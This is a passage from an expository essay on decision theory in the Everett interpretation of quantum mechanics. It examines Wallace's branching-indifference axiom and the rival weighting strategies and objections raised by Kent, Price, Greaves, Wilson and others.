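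Khawaja does not think vagueness makes the rule incoherent. The probabilities of statistical mechanics arguably depend on the assumption that the universe began in a state of low entropy, and physicists rely on them even though "low entropy" has no exact boundary. Similarly, an agent could respond to a vague proportion of branches with a vague credence. If the acceptable descriptions of the banknote machine gave proportions from 50% to 90%, the agent's credence in getting the note would cover the same range.

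Khawaja also considers treating a claim as true if it is true on every acceptable description. Then no exact credence would be the right one, but the Born rule could still be wrong. Suppose we reduce the weight of up from 0.5 to 0.1. The machine's branches stay the same, so counting still gives a credence between 0.5 and 0.9 on every description, while the Born rule gives 0.1.

This is a good answer to the claim that one cannot count branches without an exact number of them. How useful the rule is depends on the width of the range. If the acceptable descriptions gave proportions from almost 0 to almost 1, the agent would learn almost nothing from counting, and counting would no longer conflict with the Born rule on every description. So Khawaja needs the ratios to stay within limits, much as Mandolesi does. The rule is also about beliefs, and an agent who uses it to average rewards over branches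 could still be indifferent to a split that leaves the same reward on every resulting branch. The rule threatens Wallace's second defence of the axiom more directly than the axiom itself.

Kent describes an agent who violates the axiom. She chooses a particularly pretty way of dividing the quantum state into histories and uses it to count her future selves. She knows her choice has no fundamental physical significance, but thinks she needs some way of weighting her future selves and that hers is as defensible as the Born rule. According to Kent, Wallace accepts that this kind of strategy is logically consistent but objects that it is arbitrary and hard to carry out.

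Kent also suggests counting states of memory, which is less arbitrary. Someone who sees where the banknote lands has nine successors who remember getting it, one for each tile, but someone who learns only that they have been paid has one, however finely a physicist describes the floor. This method has difficulties too, because cosmic rays and other quantum events keep altering people's brains, and it is unclear which alterations produce a different state of mind. But Kent thinks it would be uncomfortable for a supposedly fundamental theory to exclude a rival strategy only because its account of the mind is too vague to determine how many successors there are.

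### The charge of circularity

Mandolesi separately objects that Wallace's reason for the axiom is circular and relies on an ambiguity in the word "reward". If rewards are prizes, an agent who keeps the same prize might still care about the branching. If rewards include everything the agent cares about, a measurement leaves them unchanged only if the agent is already indifferent to branching, which is what Wallace needs to justify.

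Wilson points out that an agent who believes branching causes pleasure or pain can, oddly, satisfy branching indifference while violating some other axiom, such as state supervenience or diachronic consistency. If rewards include everything the agent cares about, this agent will assign different rewards to acts that differ physically only in how much branching they involve.

Wallace's best answer is that the axiom only prohibits strategies that exploit artefacts of the model. On this view, agents should be indifferent to branching because the physics contains no definite number of branches for them to care about, not because of the definition of "reward". This argument is not circular, but it is only as strong as the case that there is no definite number.

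The defence of branching indifference also has to distinguish describing an act more finely from doing something more. Including the floor tiles in the description changes nothing physical, and it would be strange to value it. Rolling the quantum die does change the quantum state. To treat the die like the tiles, Wallace has to combine his two defences. He argues that because branching is always going on and nobody can measure it without making arbitrary choices, no strategy can take account of the extra branching that the die causes. If some acts did produce more branching on every reasonable description, this argument would fail, and a preference for those acts would not be based on an artefact of the description.

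The proof also needs the axiom for erasure, where neither defence applies. Wallace says that agents are indifferent to erasures by construction, because erasures remove only information the agents do not care about. Mandolesi replies that an agent can be indifferent to a record and still object to the process of destroying it, which might take much time and work and would have to include wiping the agent's own memories of the bet.

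In his unpublished paper, Wallace suggests that deliberate erasure may be unnecessary, because information about the result could disperse into the surroundings until the agent had no access to it. The agent would not care which of the many possible dispersed states came about, and so would be indifferent between the real process and an imaginary one in which both games ended in exactly the same state. This avoids the time and work of deliberate erasure, but it does not address an agent who would rather remember the bet. It also requires agents to have preferences about the imaginary process, which Wallace thinks is probably physically impossible. That requirement fits badly with his practical defence of indifference to branching.

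## May an agent care about all the branches together?

Wallace's two defences of the axiom concern a preference for more branches or for fewer. Someone can accept both and still care how good and bad results are spread across the branches. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the philosopher Huw Price (2008) argues that Everett's theory allows such preferences. Decision theory tells people how to pursue what they care about, but in Price's view it does not restrict what that may be, so long as it is real. An agent may therefore have preferences about the whole set of branches if they are all real, whereas if only one outcome happens, there is nothing beyond it to care about.

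Maximising the weighted average is itself a way of ranking whole sets of branches, as Price points out, so Wallace cannot simply reply that rational agents care only about what happens within each branch. Someone who already ranks those sets differently would be irrational, given their own preferences, to follow Wallace's ranking.

### Does low weight make suffering matter less?

Price imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. He might lose his left leg or die under the anaesthetic, but the risk is small and seems reasonable to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, so that a legless twin will wake up in another ward. This bothers him much more than the risk did. It doesn't help to know that he will certainly be the one with two legs, or that the other ward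 is on a branch of very low weight.

If there is only one world, a patient can accept a small chance of waking up legless because the legless patient will probably never exist. In Everett's theory, the legless patient is certain to exist, and his pain is real however low the weight of his branch. An Everettian therefore needs a reason to discount that pain.

Some Everettians reply that ordinary probability has the same problem. They argue that people want to win their bets, not just to have been likely to win, so it is unclear why probabilities should guide them. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Price quotes, concludes that Everettians may stipulate that weights should guide decisions. Price answers that people use probabilities to help them act when they don't know what will happen, just as they mark water on maps to help them find it. Since probabilities are made for this purpose, there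 is no mystery about why people use them that way. An agent who knows that every outcome will occur does not have this kind of ignorance.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves treats weight as a "caring measure" of how much a rational agent should care about what happens on each branch, and does not appeal to ignorance. In a passage that Kent quotes, she would rather give chocolate to her successor on the heavier branch because "more of my future lies that way". She says that successors on lighter branches are just as real, but there is less of them. Price cannot see why concern for a real person should depend on how much of that person there is. Nobody can detect the weight of their own branch, so pain on a light branch feels no milder than pain on a heavy one.

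### Fairness between future selves

Price compares an agent's future selves to the members of a family. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second division leaves six children better off and none worse off, but Price says many people would think it worse because it is unjust. If the children are replaced by future selves on seven branches, diachronic consistency rules out this judgement, because six selves prefer the unequal division and the seventh is indifferent, so the agent must prefer it too.

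Greaves replied, in a panel discussion Price describes, that all the recipients in the Everettian case are the agent. In this respect branching resembles an ordinary gamble rather than a bequest to several people. People accept pain at one time in their lives for a greater benefit at another, though they would object to one person suffering for someone else's benefit. But someone who accepts a painful operation later enjoys better health, whereas a self on a bad branch never enjoys what happens on the good ones.

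Price answers that decision theory is about what the agent cares about now, whether or not the agent will be there to experience the results. He imagines planning for the happiness of a group of children and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might now favour the child he expects to become, but rationality does not require it, and he could go on caring about them all equally. Similarly, the agent may adopt Greaves's measure because every successor is the agent, but is not required to.

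Greaves also argues that weight has no workable alternative, because the number of branches is not well defined. Price accepts that naive branch counting fails for this reason, but suggests treating outcomes as equals, so that every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on the agent, without any numerical comparison between them. If outcomes count as distinct only when they differ in something the agent cares about, splitting a branch without changing its reward creates no new outcome, so the view is compatible with branching indifference.

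Wilson notes that this version of the objection challenges diachronic consistency instead. Suppose a measurement has three results. One act pays $100 on two of them, another pays $100 on only one, and both pay nothing otherwise. Both acts produce the same two outcomes, being paid and not being paid, so an agent who treats outcomes as equals has no reason to prefer either act. But diachronic consistency requires the agent to prefer the first, because one future self does better under it and the others do equally well under both. Price admits that his suggestions fall well short of a complete decision policy.

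### Kent's alternative strategies

Kent describes several policies more precisely. Suppose an agent must choose between $100 on branches with a total weight of 0.4, with nothing on the rest, and $30 on every branch. For now, assume each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| What the agent goes by | Gamble | Sure $30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 40 | 30 | Gamble |
| Best outcome | 100 | 30 | Gamble |
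| Median outcome | 0 | 30 | Sure $30 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 30 | Sure $30 |
| Vote among future selves | 40% | 60% | Sure $30 |

To find the median, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and picks the one where the running total of weight reaches one half. In the vote, each future self supports the option that is better for it, and its vote counts in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a further measurement splits the $100 branch into two branches of weight 0.2, each with $100. The mean is still 40, the best outcome is still 100, the median and the worst are still 0, and the gamble still gets 40% of the vote. All five strategies depend only on the total weight of each reward, so they all obey branching indifference. Wallace needs other axioms to exclude every strategy except the mean.

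An agent who judges an offer by how the median self fares violates diachronic consistency. Kent illustrates this with an offer of money for standing in a radiation field. Suppose each minute kills the agent in branches carrying 30% of the remaining weight. After one minute the median self is alive and has been paid, so the agent accepts a one-minute offer. After two minutes the surviving branches carry only 49% of the original weight, so the median self is dead and the agent rejects a two-minute offer. But any self who survives the first minute would accept a second.

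Ranking acts by their worst outcome violates continuity. Such an agent prefers $100 on every branch to $30 on every branch, but the preference reverses if we move a millionth of the weight from $100 to a branch that pays nothing. Ranking acts by their best outcome also violates continuity, because adding a branch of tiny weight with a huge prize can make the agent prefer an otherwise poor act.

Kent thinks it dogmatic to call these strategies irrational. Someone who chooses by the best outcome knows that their best possible self will exist, which a gambler in a single world can't know. The median and the vote also need only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another. They can also be easier to apply than the weighted mean. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ with a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the mean by 100,000 but will usually leave the median unchanged.

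### Wallace's replies

Wallace replies to Price that an agent who worries about suffering can usually adjust their utilities. For example, the agent might assign utility 0 to getting nothing, 0.6 to $30 and 1 to $100. The gamble gives $100 a weight of 0.4, so its expected utility is 0.4, and an agent who follows the Born rule takes the sure $30. Refusing the gamble is therefore no evidence against the rule. The same agent would accept the gamble if the weight on $100 rose above 0.6.

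Adjusting utilities does not work for someone who would accept no benefit in exchange for a terrible punishment, however low the punishment's branch weight. Wallace says that this person violates continuity, and that the preference requires finer distinctions between acts than any physical agent could make. He also grants that he could allow infinite utilities, which continuity excludes. Price's agent could then follow an extended Born rule on which the punishment is infinitely bad.

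Price notes that whatever someone decides to do in an Everettian world, some of their successors will fail to do it. If every available act has some branch on which things go terribly wrong, an agent who judges acts by their worst outcome will find them tied. Kent's version of the strategy breaks ties by choosing the act that gives the worst outcome the least weight, so weight would then matter to this agent.

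The bequest is harder for Wallace to accommodate. Whatever values he assigns to $1,000 and $1,100, six selves with the larger sum and one with the smaller will do better on average than seven with the smaller, as long as more money is better. But a preference for equality can be defined precisely. One strategy on Kent's list adds a term that depends on pairs of branches. For example, an agent could take the mean and subtract four times the average gap between selves, weighting each pair by the product of the two branches' weights. With seven branches of equal weight, the equal division scores 1,000. The unequal one has a mean of about 1,086 and an average gap of about 24.5, so it scores about 988. Splitting a branch changes neither the mean nor the average gap, so the strategy obeys branching indifference.

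Wallace could say that getting $1,000 while others get more is a different reward from getting $1,000 when everyone does. He gives this kind of answer to a similar proposal from the philosopher Adam Elga, who imagines a student who prefers physics to history but would like to study physics on one branch and history on another. Wallace replies that if the historian would later switch to physics, the plan violates diachronic consistency. If the historian would not switch, studying history as part of the plan is a separate reward with a higher utility, and the student follows the Born rule. Wallace adds that decision theory could not be applied if the value of every outcome depended on its circumstances like this, because no two acts would offer the same reward.

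Much therefore depends on whether rationality requires diachronic consistency. Wallace defends the requirement because agents in constant conflict with their future selves could hardly act, but he accepts isolated conflicts. For example, sending a copy of oneself on a dangerous errand and making sure the copy carries it out may be callous but is not irrational.

Kent builds on this concession. Someone may now want their successors to include both a king and a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. Kent adds that people's values change over their lives, partly because of their own decisions, so real agents satisfy the axiom only roughly and for short periods. This shows that people can act without perfect consistency, and the proof needs more than rough consistency. But Wallace worries about conflicts that recur whenever the agent branches, and one wish for variety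 does not show that an agent could live with them.

In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) ask why anyone should be rational in the way these axioms require. In a single world, one could answer that it makes success more likely, but an Everettian who is still trying to derive probability cannot say this. Some branches will contain agents who prosper by doing the opposite of what seems sensible, whom Adlam and Barandes call "Costanza agents" after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The Everettian cannot dismiss these agents as improbable before deriving probability, and Mandolesi made the same point about branches with the wrong statistics.

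They make the same objection to arguments that anyone who departs from the Born rule is certain to lose money, since on some branches the bookmaker never collects. The objection works well against arguments based on promised success or threatened loss, but it is less effective against Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency, which does not depend on success. However, that defence does not explain why an agent who can deliberate should also satisfy continuity.

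### Would more branches mean more happy people?

The strategies above do not dispute branching indifference, but Wilson describes an ethical objection to it. Suppose God offers to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe, full of people with reasonably happy lives. The copies would never affect us, but according to many theories of population ethics, we would have a reason to accept. If so, it is unclear why we should be indifferent to creating similar people by branching.

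Valuing additional people in this way leads to a version of Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Parfit argued from plausible assumptions that for any population, however happy, there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Wilson points out that an Everettian could similarly have reason to cause as much branching as possible, even at great personal sacrifice. Under the total counting rule, for example, an agent should give up a life worth 100 on one branch for lives worth 1 on a thousand branches. Parfit's problem affects anyone who values additional happy people, including people on distant planets, so even if it seems to favour the axiom, it does not explain why only people on other branches should be left out.

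Greaves's caring measure would explain branching indifference, because splitting a branch divides its weight among the resulting branches without changing the total. But this assumes that an agent's concern should follow weight, which Price disputes.

Wilson argues instead that other branches are alternative possibilities, not additional parts of the actual world. He adopts Saunders's view that the worlds run in parallel and never share a past. Two worlds can be exactly alike until a measurement and then differ. Each agent lives in only one of them and does not know which before the measurement. Wilson calls his position indexicalism because "actual" refers to the speaker's own world, as "here" refers to the speaker's own location.

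On this view, God's distant copies would be actual people but the people on other branches would not. Suppose an agent wins a prize and someone then rolls a quantum die. The roll creates six ways for the agent's own world to be one in which they win, not six actual winners. The agent cares about whether they win, so the number of ways doesn't matter. Indexicalism would also answer Price's question about low weight, because the legless patient would probably not be actual, just as in an ordinary gamble.

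Accepting this defence means giving up Wallace's hope of avoiding metaphysical commitments. Wilson says that quantum mechanics does not settle whether worlds share a past or run in parallel, and he chooses the parallel view because it makes sense of probability. Kent objects to Saunders's related account of uncertainty. He argues that the equations describe one Alice before a measurement and two afterwards, and that nothing in them beforehand corresponds to an Alice who will see "up". Anyone who wants an earlier Alice for each result should, in his view, add her to the theory explicitly. Wilson uses a mathematical construction by Saunders to show that the parallel view is consistent with the physics, but consistency does not show that the view is true.

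Wilson also has to reject the ethical view that morality means maximising the total good wherever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. David Lewis, who believed that all possible worlds are real, had to reject it too, but thought this no great loss because he considered the view a philosopher's invention. Wilson agrees, and says that an ethics limited to the actual world leads to the same practical verdicts as a universal ethics would if there were only one world.

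But Wilson does not deny that people on other branches are real, and they can truly call their own world actual. Price's argument requires only that what an agent cares about be real. An agent could accept indexicalism and still want fewer people to suffer on other branches, much as the man in Price's story could keep caring about all the children after learning that he would become one of them. To show that every rational agent must be indifferent to branching, Wilson also needs the claim that we should care only about what is actual. He defends this claim by arguing that ethics should adapt to the best overall metaphysical theory, but that will not persuade someone who thinks such a theory must respect concern for everyone who is real.
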